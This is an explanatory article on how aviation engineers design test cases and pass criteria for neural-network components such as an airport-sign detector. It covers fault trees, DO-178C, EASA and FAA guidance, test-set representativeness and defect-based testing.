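# Designing Test Cases for the Safety Analysis of AI Components in Aircraft Systems

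## How aircraft systems are assessed for safety, and why learned components do not fit

Engineers are building aircraft systems that include a function trained from data, usually a neural network. Before such a system can enter service, its maker has to show an aviation authority that dangerous failures will be rare enough, and much of the evidence comes from tests. To design a test case, engineers choose an input or a scenario, set a rule for judging the output, and link the test to a written requirement or a known hazard. This work is slow but well understood for ordinary aircraft software, because engineers start from a specification of what the software must do. A trained function is only partly specified, and the rest of its behaviour comes from the training examples.

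Researchers have studied the problem using a few example systems. One uses a camera to detect airport signs and warns a taxiing aircraft's crew before the aircraft enters a closed area. Another is a neural network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, and a third uses a camera to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline.

### From hazards to safety objectives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies them in Europe. Neither agency tells manufacturers exactly how to work. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that the agencies recognise certain industry standards as acceptable ways to show compliance, though the standards have no legal force of their own. ARP4754 and ARP4761, from the engineering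 society SAE International, cover the development and the safety assessment of whole systems. DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA, covers software.

The process begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, and work out what happens if each one stops or gives wrong results. This produces a list of failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft or system that are caused by failures or errors and can harm the aircraft or the people aboard. Engineers classify the severity of each failure condition by its worst credible effect. The severity determines the safety objective, which is the highest acceptable average probability of the failure condition, and the assurance level, which is how rigorously the function must be developed.

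| Severity | Safety objective, per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | none | E |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is one event in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A minor condition is, for example, a slight loss of safety margin or a little more work for the crew. Both the figures and the unit vary between assessments. In a sample assessment for vision-based landing, Durand and colleagues class a failure to detect the runway as major and allow it a probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach.

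How severe a function's failure is depends on what the aircraft does with its output, whatever technology produces it. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel put the same sign-detecting network into three hypothetical systems. As an aid that reads signs aloud to the pilot, it needs only level D, since the pilot can still see the signs. As a monitor that warns the crew and then brakes if they do nothing, it needs level C. On an aircraft that taxis itself, it needs level B or A.

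### A small fault tree

Once engineers have an outline design, they carry out a preliminary system safety assessment, dividing each safety objective among the parts of the system. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a version of the sign detector. A forward-facing camera feeds a network that detects no-entry signs, and a controller uses the result to alert the cockpit through the flight warning system. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves braking out of scope. The crew's lookout remains the main protection, so both loss and malfunction of the alert count as minor, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

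Pai revises an earlier assessment of the same system. The earlier assessment treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, but the alert can also fail to come when the camera, the controller and the warning system are all powered and working, so a hardware monitor would detect no fault. This kind of failure matters for every component trained from data.

A fault tree combines such failures using OR and AND logic to give the probability of the failure condition at the top. In the simplified tree below, the first branch uses the budget from the published assessment, and the other two figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

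```
No alert at a no-entry sign            7 × 10⁻⁴ per flight
└─ OR
   ├─ sign detection fails             4 × 10⁻⁴
   ├─ controller hardware fails        2 × 10⁻⁴
   └─ warning system hardware fails    1 × 10⁻⁴
```

Any one of the three events is enough to suppress the alert. If they are independent, the probability of the top event is 1 − (1 − 0.0004)(1 − 0.0002)(1 − 0.0001), which for numbers this small is almost exactly their sum, 7 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. For an average flight of four hours, that is 1.75 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, well within the objective.

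AND logic multiplies the probabilities of failures. Suppose that the aircraft enters the closed area only if the alert is missing and the crew also overlooks the sign, and that crews overlook it on one flight in a thousand. The product is 7 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. That figure holds only if the two failures are independent, and they may well not be, because fog or low sun can hide a sign from both the pilot and the camera. Engineers therefore look for common causes before they multiply the probabilities.

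The assessment then halves the published budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ because it assumes two no-entry signs per flight, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the learned component. Pai states this figure per flight, and elsewhere per taxi operation, but the halving makes most sense if the figure applies to each encounter with a sign.

When the design is complete, engineers carry out the system safety assessment. They replace budgets with evidence and confirm that the hardware meets its share of each safety objective and that the development team worked to the assigned assurance level. For software, only the assurance-level check applies.

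### How engineers test ordinary airborne software

Under DO-178C, testers derive test cases from requirements. For example, a requirement might be that the system shall warn the crew when height is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. A tester can write cases for this requirement without having seen the code. Normal-range tests would check that the warning sounds at 400 feet with the gear up and stays silent at 400 feet with the gear down. Robustness tests would supply abnormal inputs, such as a negative height or a frozen height signal, and check that the software still behaves acceptably.

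Traceability means that each requirement must be linked to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the test results. The links must also run backwards, so that an auditor can find out why any line of code is there. Code that traces to no requirement does not belong in the aircraft.

Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the requirement-based tests exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the landing-gear rule, three tests achieve that: low with gear up, low with gear down, and high with gear up. The measure is useful because if no test reaches a line, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not exist.

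Level D has no structural coverage objective, which is one reason why Dmitriev and colleagues could get their sign detector through it.

### Why software has an assurance level and no failure rate

Hardware wears out, and identical parts fail at different times, so engineers can count failures over many hours and put a rate into a fault tree. Software does not wear out, and it always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, so its errors are human mistakes that someone could have found. For this reason, as Pai notes, DO-178C deliberately avoids quantitative reliability. It relies on a disciplined process to find and remove mistakes. The recommended practice for fault trees also leaves out errors in conventional software.

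One might think that a trained network belongs on the software side of this line. Once training has ended it is a fixed function, and just as repeatable. Pai nevertheless gives it a failure probability, and the argument is worth following because most later work on test evidence depends on some version of it. The randomness comes from the inputs. If P(x) is the probability of meeting input x in service, and e(x) is 1 when the model's output for x is wrong and 0 when it is right, then

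P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x), summed over all inputs x.

The failure probability depends on both the model and its surroundings, so a figure that omits the surroundings is meaningless. In an invented example, a sign detector errs on 1% of daylight images and 20% of dusk images. If 10% of its images are taken at dusk, it fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 2.9% of all images. At an airline that flies more evening services, with 40% of images taken at dusk, the same network would fail on 8.6%.

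Pai's formula applies equally well to conventional software, because a coding error also produces wrong outputs on a fixed set of inputs that turn up with some frequency. The difference is in the errors engineers expect to remain after development. They aim to remove every error they can find from conventional code, and the standard treats any that remain as a matter of confidence in the development process. But they expect a trained model to produce wrong outputs even after flawless development, often on several per cent of images. A fault tree that left these out would probably omit the most frequent failure in the system.

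Durand and colleagues still want the development process to match the assurance level, but they also want an estimate of the failure probability. They report that EASA considers this estimate necessary but not sufficient.

### What a learned component is

A learned component is the part of an aircraft system made up of a trained model and the processing before and after it. In the sign detector, the processing before the model prepares the camera images. The processing after it collects the model's results for twelve successive images and confirms a sign if there are enough detections. The model is a trained function, typically with millions of numerical parameters, or weights. Work on certification mostly excludes models that keep learning in service, because the model in flight would no longer be the one that was tested.

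Every learned component needs an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the conditions in which the component is meant to work and gives the range and, ideally, the frequency of each. For the sign detector, these conditions would include lighting, visibility, and the distance and angle of the sign.

Developers divide their data into three sets. The learning algorithm uses the training set to adjust the weights. Developers use the validation set to choose among versions and settings. The test set is for the final measurement, and its value depends on nobody having used it for anything else. A model can do well on familiar images by fitting their incidental features, and only new data will reveal this. Developers want to know the generalisation error, which is the expected error on inputs from the operating distribution, including inputs that are new to the model. Durand and colleagues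 would have a separate quality or certification team keep the test set hidden from the developers.

The sign-detector project shows how hard that rule is to follow. Dmitriev and colleagues generated images of four airports in a flight simulator, kept 500, shuffled them, and assigned 55% to training, 15% to validation and 30% to testing. They added about 50 real images from taxiing videos. Their early models did worse on the test images than on the validation images, so they studied the failures, added training data for the weak conditions, corrected faulty labels and tested again. The final model exceeded 99% on the combined test images, against a requirement of 95%. These were sensible engineering steps, but they meant that the test failures helped shape the model, so the 99% figure probably overstates how well it would perform on signs at a fifth airport.

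### Where the method breaks

The first difficulty is writing the requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote that the network shall operate in normal lighting and clear visibility, and shall recognise a sign between 10 and 30 pixels high. A tester can use these requirements, but they do not define what a sign looks like in pixels. No one knows how to write that definition, which is why the engineers trained a network. The training images provide that information. The team acknowledged this and treated the training set as part of the software's requirements, with peer review for accuracy and consistency. Reviewers can confirm that each image has the right label, but it is much harder for them to notice that an image is missing.

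Learned components also break traceability. An engineer can explain why a line in a conventional autopilot contains a particular constant, but nobody can explain one weight among millions in this way, because the weight comes from no requirement or law of physics and its effect on the output changes with the input. Durand and colleagues conclude that tracing has to run through the data. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly concedes that the usual flow-down of requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour.

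Structural coverage fits neural networks even less well, because engineers can achieve it and still learn almost nothing. A network's code consists largely of loops that multiply numbers, add them up and pass the sums through a simple function, so nearly any image executes nearly all of it. One photograph of an empty taxiway could execute every statement. The weights determine how the network behaves, and statement coverage does not measure them. Researchers have proposed substitutes that measure which artificial neurons the tests activate, but Dmitriev and colleagues judge that these need further study before anyone can match them to assurance levels.

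The third break is the most serious for anyone choosing test cases, because testers cannot rely on grouping similar inputs. In conventional software, if the landing-gear warning works at 400 feet, it will work at 401, because both heights take the same path through the code. Testers can check one member of each group, plus the boundaries, and reasonably skip the rest. In a trained model, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, so a correct answer on one image does not guarantee a correct answer on the next. When the model is wrong, the code may have no fault, and there is no line to repair. Developers can add data and retrain, but the new function may fail on images that the old one handled.

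Even the pass rule for a robustness test is hard to set. For images in poor light, Dmitriev and colleagues accepted either a correct detection or no detection. That is reasonable for a convenience feature that reads signs aloud, but in Pai's system, failing to detect a no-entry sign is the hazard.

The team still concluded that a level D version can meet every applicable DO-178C objective. They found no way to do this for level C and above, where structural coverage and detailed low-level requirements begin to apply. A follow-up study, *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), aimed for level C using architectural mitigation, which means designing the surrounding system to limit how much depends on the network. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) tries a different argument for level A, based on general properties that any acceptable system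 should have.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

No finished standard exists yet to replace the parts of DO-178C that do not fit learned components. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The committee first produced SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which reviewed the existing standards for compatibility with machine learning and outlined what a new one would need. The new standard, to be numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, went out for public comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

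Its publication has been delayed repeatedly. In mid-2025, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave a target of 31 December 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 in slides for an FAA meeting. That date has passed, and the current version of EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Three supporting reports, including one on use cases, should follow by the end of June 2027.

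EASA is writing law as well as guidance. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), but it had not appeared when Ryan reported.

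Meanwhile, applicants in Europe work from EASA's concept papers, which are guidance. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers assistance to humans (Level 1) and cooperation with them (Level 2). These levels describe the human's role and are unrelated to assurance levels A to E. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation and further techniques such as reinforcement learning.

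The FAA has committed itself to less than EASA has. It accepts DO-178C for aircraft software, but its slides on certification (FAA, 2024) list the unique attributes of AI as an obstacle to traditional software assurance. Its main policy document, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, dates from July 2024. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) points out that the document contains no timetable, unlike EASA's roadmap. The FAA does not appear to have issued a general policy on airborne learned components since then. As Durand and colleagues describe, an aviation authority and each applicant agree on which standards the applicant may use to show compliance. Until a standard for learned components is finished, a manufacturer therefore has to negotiate much of what its tests must show.

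## What makes a test case adequate when behaviour is only partly specified

Before a manufacturer and an authority can agree on what tests must show, they have to distinguish whether a single test case is well made from whether the whole test set supports the manufacturer's claim. A thousand well-made cases prove little if they all come from one sunny afternoon at one airport, or if nobody wrote down the pass criteria beforehand, however varied the images are.

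For ordinary airborne software, a tester can get most of the test inputs and expected results from the specification. A requirement to recognise no-entry signs doesn't specify which of the countless possible images to use, or whether a sign half hidden by a snowbank still counts. Someone has to make these decisions and record them where an auditor can challenge them.

### The airport-sign detector

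The network in the sign detector processes each camera image independently. For each sign it finds, it outputs a box around the sign, a class such as "no entry", and a confidence score. Ordinary code then applies the twelve-image rule, and only a confirmed no-entry sign leads to an alert. *Runway Sign Classifier* also describes using the same equipment to alert the crew or brake when the aircraft is about to cross a holding-position sign without clearance.

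Because of the twelve-image rule, the model and the component can fail in different ways. Suppose, for illustration, that the component needs at least eight detections in twelve images to confirm a sign. Two models each miss eight images in a run of 24, so both score 67% on single images. The first misses every third image, which gives eight detections in the first twelve, and the component confirms the sign. The second misses the first eight images, while the sun is glinting off the sign. The component then has only four detections after twelve images, and the alert comes late. A test of the component therefore needs a sequence of images, although a test of the model can use single images.

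### One complete test case

A full test case has five parts: an input or scenario, the context in which it runs, a rule for judging the output, an acceptance limit, and a link to a hazard or requirement. Here is an invented example for the sign detector.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Dusk, wet taxiway, no rain. The aircraft taxis at 10 knots towards a closed taxiway. One no-entry sign stands on the left, with snow over its lowest quarter. The camera sends two images a second, starting when the sign is 10 pixels high and about 90 metres away. |
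| Context | Model version 1.4 on the aircraft's own computer, with the production camera and a clean lens. Taxi lights on. No earlier detections in memory. The airport appears nowhere in the development data. |
| Judging rule | An annotator who has not seen the model's output marks the sign in each image. An image counts as a detection if the model reports "no entry" and its box overlaps the marked box by at least half. |
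| Acceptance limit | The component confirms the sign by the twelfth image, when the aircraft is still about 60 metres away, and confirms no other sign. |
| Link | Requirement: confirm every no-entry sign in time to alert the crew. Hazard: no alert at a no-entry sign, through the fault-tree event "sign detection fails". |

Without its scenario, a test case is only a folder of images. Nobody can tell which conditions it represents, so it cannot count as evidence for any claim about dusk or snow. If the folder holds only single images, the case also never tests the twelve-image rule.

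If a test case leaves out the context, a pass may not carry over to the aircraft. Engineers often convert a trained model to lower-precision arithmetic before loading it onto flight hardware, and the conversion can change borderline outputs. EASA therefore expects applicants to assess the differences between the development and target platforms, and to test the component both on its target hardware and inside its subsystem with the sensors connected. The component's starting state can also affect the result. If six detections of an earlier no-entry sign are still in the twelve-image window, the component needs only two more to confirm the next sign.

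If a test case has no rule for judging the output, two testers can score the same run differently. One might accept a bounding box that includes the signpost and half a bush, while the other rejects it. The rule also has to suit the hazard. The lenient rule that Dmitriev and colleagues used for poor light would pass the failure this case is meant to detect.

When nobody has set an acceptance limit, the team decides after the test whether a result such as seven detections out of twelve is good enough, and a team with a deadline will usually decide that it is. EASA has a similar concern about data sets, and wants applicants to settle how they will choose their statistical checks before running them, so that they don't justify the choice afterwards.

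Each test case needs a link to a requirement or a hazard. Without one, safety engineers cannot tell which event in the fault tree a failed case belongs to, so they cannot act on it. EASA's robustness tests include "adversarial" cases, which testers design to upset the model and do not derive from any requirement. These cases need a link to a hazard, because otherwise a failure shows only that someone can fool the model.

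### What a test set needs

Measuring how often the detector misses signs requires a set of test cases, and that set must meet criteria that do not apply to individual cases.

Completeness means covering every relevant combination of conditions, however rare. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists six features that could cause problems for a road-sign detector: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it. With three or four grades each, they make 1,728 combinations.

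A completeness figure measures coverage only of the conditions someone has listed. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, checked the images for a model that finds railway tracks and found 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.71%. But the weather labels covered sun, cloud and rain, not fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the model's score, which measures how well the areas it marks overlap the true ones, fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

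EASA defines representative data as data sampled independently from the right distribution. For a single quantity such as time of day, standard statistical tests can compare the data with the expected distribution. EASA concedes that such tests might be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) checks each ODD parameter separately against its expected distribution. A dataset can pass that check and still have the wrong mix of combinations. For example, if a tenth of taxi runs meet fog and a fifth take place at dusk, a dataset with the right share of each may contain no runs in fog at dusk. A separate completeness check covers combinations. It comes second because adding data to correct the distribution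 would change the mix of combinations.

The test set must also be independent of the data used to develop the model. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the training or validation data, though it might accept some overlap at low criticality. This rule alone does not ensure independence, because a camera approaching a sign takes dozens of nearly identical images. If a developer shuffles them and uses half for training and half for testing, the sets share no images, but every sign in the test set also appears in the training set. Dividing the data by airport, or at least by taxi run, avoids this. Dmitriev and colleagues shuffled their images, so their test set showed airports that were also in the training data.

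Test data also become less independent each time developers study a test failure and retrain the model. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set and force the applicant to create a new one. Paterson and colleagues allow for such retraining by using three datasets. Developers train and tune the model on development data, then compare candidate models on internal test data, and may go back and improve a model that does badly. Verification data stay outside the developers' control and are used only when the developers think the model is fit for release. Most of the loss of independence then occurs in the internal test data, where the team can tolerate it.

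The required size of the test set depends on the claim it must support. To support a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per sign encounter with 95% confidence, a representative set needs about 15,000 encounters with no failures. These must be separate encounters, because twelve images of one sign count as only one test of the component.

The last criterion is the power to reveal faults, which conflicts strongly with representativeness. Suppose that one encounter in 2,000 combines dusk, a wet surface and snow on the sign, and that the detector misses half of these signs. This condition alone causes 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per encounter, which exceeds the whole budget. A representative set of 3,000 encounters would contain one or two such cases on average, with a 22% chance of containing none and a 47% chance of showing no failure of this kind. With 15,000 encounters, the chance of showing no such failure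 drops to about 2%, but few projects can collect that many.

Testers could instead collect 300 snowy signs at dusk, and they would find the weakness within an hour. But if those 300 are half of the test set and the detector gets everything else right, its failure rate on the set is 25%, which does not match its failure rate at any real airport.

Making a representative test set more complete distorts it less than adding deliberately difficult cases. Adding one case for each of 500 empty combinations to a representative set of 15,000 changes only about 3% of the whole. It is sensible to keep the difficult cases in a separate pool, which testers make as hard as they reasonably can. The other pool follows operational frequencies and gives the failure rate. Testers should not quote a single pass rate across both pools.

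### Why a test can land on a fault and still pass

One case per combination is also weak evidence because a test can reach a fault without revealing it. The software researcher Jeffrey Voas explained why with his propagation-infection-execution model. To expose a fault, a test must first execute the faulty part of the program. The fault must then infect the program's state by making some internal value wrong. Finally, the wrong value must propagate to an output that someone checks.

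The landing-gear warning shows all three. It should sound below 500 feet with the gear up, but suppose the programmer typed 550. A test at 400 feet with the gear up executes the faulty line but produces no wrong internal value, because 400 is below both numbers. A test at 520 feet with the gear down produces a wrong value, because the program classes the aircraft as low, but the warning correctly stays silent because the gear is down. Only a test between 500 and 550 feet with the gear up exposes the mistake.

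In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) apply the model to tests of a learned component. They divide the range of each operating condition into bins and count a combination of bins as covered once one test scenario falls inside it. They acknowledge that this meets only the first of Voas's conditions, so covering the ODD is necessary but does not guarantee correct behaviour.

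Suppose the sign detector's network has come to depend on contrast between a sign and its background, so that snow behind a sign lowers its scores. One test for snow at dusk shows the sign against a dark hangar, and the scores don't drop. In a second test, there is snow behind the sign and the scores drop, but they stay above the detection threshold. In a third, the scores fall below the threshold in four of twelve images, but the component still confirms the sign from the other eight. All three tests pass. Because the confirmation rule is designed to tolerate the network's errors, the final alert doesn't reveal them. A tester who also records the score for every image would notice the problem in the second and third tests.

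Running several tests in each bin makes it less likely that a failure is missed by chance. If the detector fails on a fifth of the encounters in some bin, a single test there passes 80% of the time. It takes 14 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and those tests must differ in ways that affect the model's output, which the testers may not know.

### Choosing test data by the defects it could expose

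Testers can improve their chances of finding faults by using defect-based testing, a method from ordinary software. They list recurring mistakes, such as division by zero, and choose inputs that would expose them. Sahu and Carlan, of the safety company Edge Case Research, adapt the method to learned components.

This approach begins with defect classes, which are general kinds of wrong behaviour or shortcomings in the data. A defect model is a single instance of a class, and it separates the inputs that a component gets wrong from those it gets right. For a sign detector, "misses a sign" would be a class and "misses a sign with snow on it" a defect model. A fitness function scores candidate test data by how badly the component performs on them, for example by the false negative rate, which is the share of real signs that the component misses. Under this approach, a test set is good if it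 exposes the component to problematic inputs, and adequate if it uncovers defects from every class that engineers have identified as safety-critical.

Engineers choose a measure of data quality, identify the defect class it addresses, and apply the measure to the test set. If the result falls short of the target, they add data, run the component on the new data, and check that its performance drops, which is the sign that the additions are useful. They can then repeat the procedure with another measure.

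Sahu and Carlan tested a stop-sign recogniser using a public collection of German traffic-sign photographs. The model missed 3.33% of stop signs in the original images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. When they added small, calculated disturbances to images of other things, the model reported a stop sign in 25.82% of them. It missed 98.33% of the stop signs in synthetic images built to activate combinations of artificial neurons that no original image had activated.

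The snow result is useful because vehicles do meet snow and the original set had none. The 98.33% is much harder to interpret, because a fitness function scores any data highly if the model does badly on it, and every model does badly on an image too distorted for any driver to read. Sahu and Carlan accept that engineers should check whether an artificial image could occur within the ODD. They altered existing photographs only because they lacked the resources to collect new ones, and they leave open whether synthetic data could serve instead. For an aircraft component, the realism check ought to come before the fitness function, so that the difficult pool does not fill up with images that no camera would ever take.

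For the sign detector, the defect classes might include missing a sign, reporting one that is not there, mistaking one sign for another, and confirming a sign too late. Testing only on single images would never expose the last of these. The method also misses any defect that nobody thought to list. To deal with what remains, Sahu and Carlan propose a runtime monitor, software that looks for unfamiliar inputs during operation and blocks the model from acting on them. With a monitor in place, the miss rate on snowy stop signs fell to 7.9%. That figure counts only the images that the monitor let through, so a monitor that rejected every difficult image would appear perfect by this measure.

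### What the certification frameworks require

DO-178C as it stands, at level D, is the least demanding of the available frameworks. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, apply it by having the system engineers train the model and hand it to the software team as if it were a set of low-level requirements, which programmers then turn into code. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so nobody has to trace or review the weights. Testers derive normal-range and robustness cases from the written requirements above the model, and an analyst confirms that each requirement has tests.

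This leaves almost everything about the images undefined. A requirement to recognise signs in clear weather counts as tested whether the test uses one photograph or ten thousand. The argument also does not extend beyond level D. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 would extend to level C for models trained on labelled examples and fixed before service.

In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA deals with the data directly. Four of its objectives form a chain:

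- Under DA-04, the applicant writes quality requirements for all the data, including their completeness, representativeness and independence.
- Under DM-07, the applicant verifies the data against those requirements.
- Under DM-08, the applicant confirms that the test set covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
- Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that the tests of the trained model's performance covered all pairs of ODD parameters.

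What DM-08 requires depends on the word "necessary", which EASA does not define. EASA suggests checking coverage by dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data points in each, but the applicant chooses the size of the cells and how many points are enough. The rule about pairs is more definite but requires only modest coverage. If it means pairs of values, the six road-sign features above have 183 pairs, compared with 1,728 full combinations, so tests that cover every pair could easily miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide.

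EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a two-year research project, offers a grid for selecting methods to check completeness and representativeness. An engineer who has chosen a method still does not know what result is good enough. There is little sign that later work has closed this gap. NPA 2025-07 covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Nine months after the NPA came out, Stefani and colleagues were still working from the concept paper's objectives. They found that existing guidance specified no way to quantify completeness or representativeness, and proposed their own thresholds for representativeness.

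Paterson and colleagues, by contrast, argue that verification data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases. Their framework, AMLAS, comes from the University of York and is meant for several industries. Developers use it to produce a safety case, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence. Under AMLAS, development data should be relevant, accurate, complete and balanced, with enough examples of each class. Verification data need only be relevant and accurate, but the people who gather them should adopt an adversarial mindset. In the road-sign example, they would include images at the extremes of each feature and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

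This conflicts with DM-08 less in practice than it appears to, because EASA has separate objectives for small disturbances, edge cases and inputs from outside the ODD. An applicant who meets these and DM-08 ends up with something like the two pools described earlier. A verification set built to AMLAS alone supplies only the difficult pool. It could not pass as representative, and its failure rate would be useless in a fault tree, so a developer who needs a failure rate has to collect the other pool too. Paterson and colleagues also set no general standard for when verification data are sufficient, so the developer writes a justification and reviewers decide whether it is convincing.

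The Overarching Properties are more abstract still. The FAA and NASA are considering them as a basis for approving software that the existing standards do not fit. A product must have all three:

- Intent: the written description of the product's behaviour captures what people actually need from it.
- Correctness: the product does what the description says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
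- Innocuity: anything in the product beyond that description does no unacceptable harm.

Correctness covers less of a learned component's behaviour than usual because the component is only partly specified. Suppose the sign detector raises an alert at a red advertising board. Engineers could call this a failure of intent, because nobody wrote down what the detector should do about advertisements, or a failure of innocuity, because the model has learned a behaviour that nobody wanted. Either way, testers have to look for outputs that the written requirements do not cover, and tests derived from those requirements will seldom reveal them.

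In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, engineers from the GE companies build safety arguments on the three properties. They had earlier tried the approach on a level D system, but moved to a hypothetical level A system because the first had only minor consequences and a fairly simple environment. They think the argument must connect details such as accuracy and training data to the hazards of the whole system, rather than analyse the model in isolation. The properties do not set a number of tests, a measure of coverage or an acceptable failure rate, so engineers must propose these for each premise of the argument and persuade the authority to accept them.

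*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, by NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), sets out the kinds of evidence that the FAA might call for, including data that are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate. It states that it does not consider how much evidence is sufficient for a given level of criticality. Until an authority sets that amount, engineers have to work it out from the hazards of each aircraft system.

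## Turning hazards into test conditions and pass marks

Engineers can use the hazards of an aircraft system to decide which situations to test a learned component in and how often it may fail and still pass. To find the situations, they identify how the aircraft could come to harm and recreate those circumstances. To set the pass mark, they divide the safety objective among the parts of the system to get the learned component's allowed failure rate, then convert that to a failure rate per image.

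### From failure condition to scenario

The sign detector is meant to prevent an aircraft from entering a prohibited area, such as a one-way taxiway from the wrong end, or leaving the surfaces meant for aircraft and rolling onto a road. The functional hazard assessment concentrates on the alert, which can be lost or malfunction. For Pai, malfunction covers both a missing alert and an inadvertent one, which warns of a sign that isn't there.

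These conditions need different tests. To test for loss of the alert, engineers can disconnect the camera or cut power to the controller and check that the crew finds out. For a missing alert, they need taxi runs towards real no-entry signs that are hard to see. For an inadvertent alert, they need runs past red boards and other lookalikes, without any no-entry signs. Misclassifying a condition can therefore remove a whole group of tests. According to Pai, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) classifies a missing alert as a loss of the alert. A team working from that assessment could test for missing alerts just by disconnecting equipment, without ever showing the network a sign that is hard to see.

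Some numbers in the scenario also come from the hazard. Pai gives a maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, and 85 metres as the greatest distance at which the component must detect a sign. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the component to confirm the sign, so the network has to process about ten images a second to fill its twelve-image window. At 10 knots, the component has 13 seconds. A team that tests only at low taxi speeds is therefore unlikely to see a late alert, however many signs it uses.

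A requirement for such a component needs a deadline as well as a probability. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) gives examples from a perception system that combines conventional and learned sensors. One requires the system to detect an intrusion on the runway, with a probability above 0.9999, before the aircraft reaches an unsafe separation distance. Another requires a runway detector, once accurate, to stay accurate for ten time steps with a probability above 0.99.

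The situations to test depend on how the component is used. *Case Study*, from the Technical University of Munich's Institute of Flight System Dynamics, describes a safety-monitor version of the sign detector in which the system makes emergency stops at do-not-enter signs and the pilot can override them. In this version, a false detection can abruptly stop an aircraft with another close behind, so tests for false detections become more important. Some of these tests need a pilot who tries to use the override.

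### Unsafe control actions as a source of tests

A functional hazard assessment starts from functions that fail, but some accidents happen even when every part works as its designers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also covers those accidents. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that send commands and receive feedback.

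For each command, the engineers look for unsafe control actions, which are combinations of a command and a context that lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe because it is missing when needed, comes when it should not, comes too early, too late or out of order, or stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, they work out why a controller might act that way, given its decision rules and the feedback it receives.

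McCafferty and Bumgardner follow the method through to test points in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*. Their aircraft was a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. They analysed 33 commands and found 73 unsafe control actions. In one, the ground station raises the flaps while the aircraft is flying slowly, which can lead to a loss of controlled flight. The operator might do this without realising how slowly the aircraft is flying, perhaps because the head-up display shows the wrong airspeed or does not mark the stall speed.

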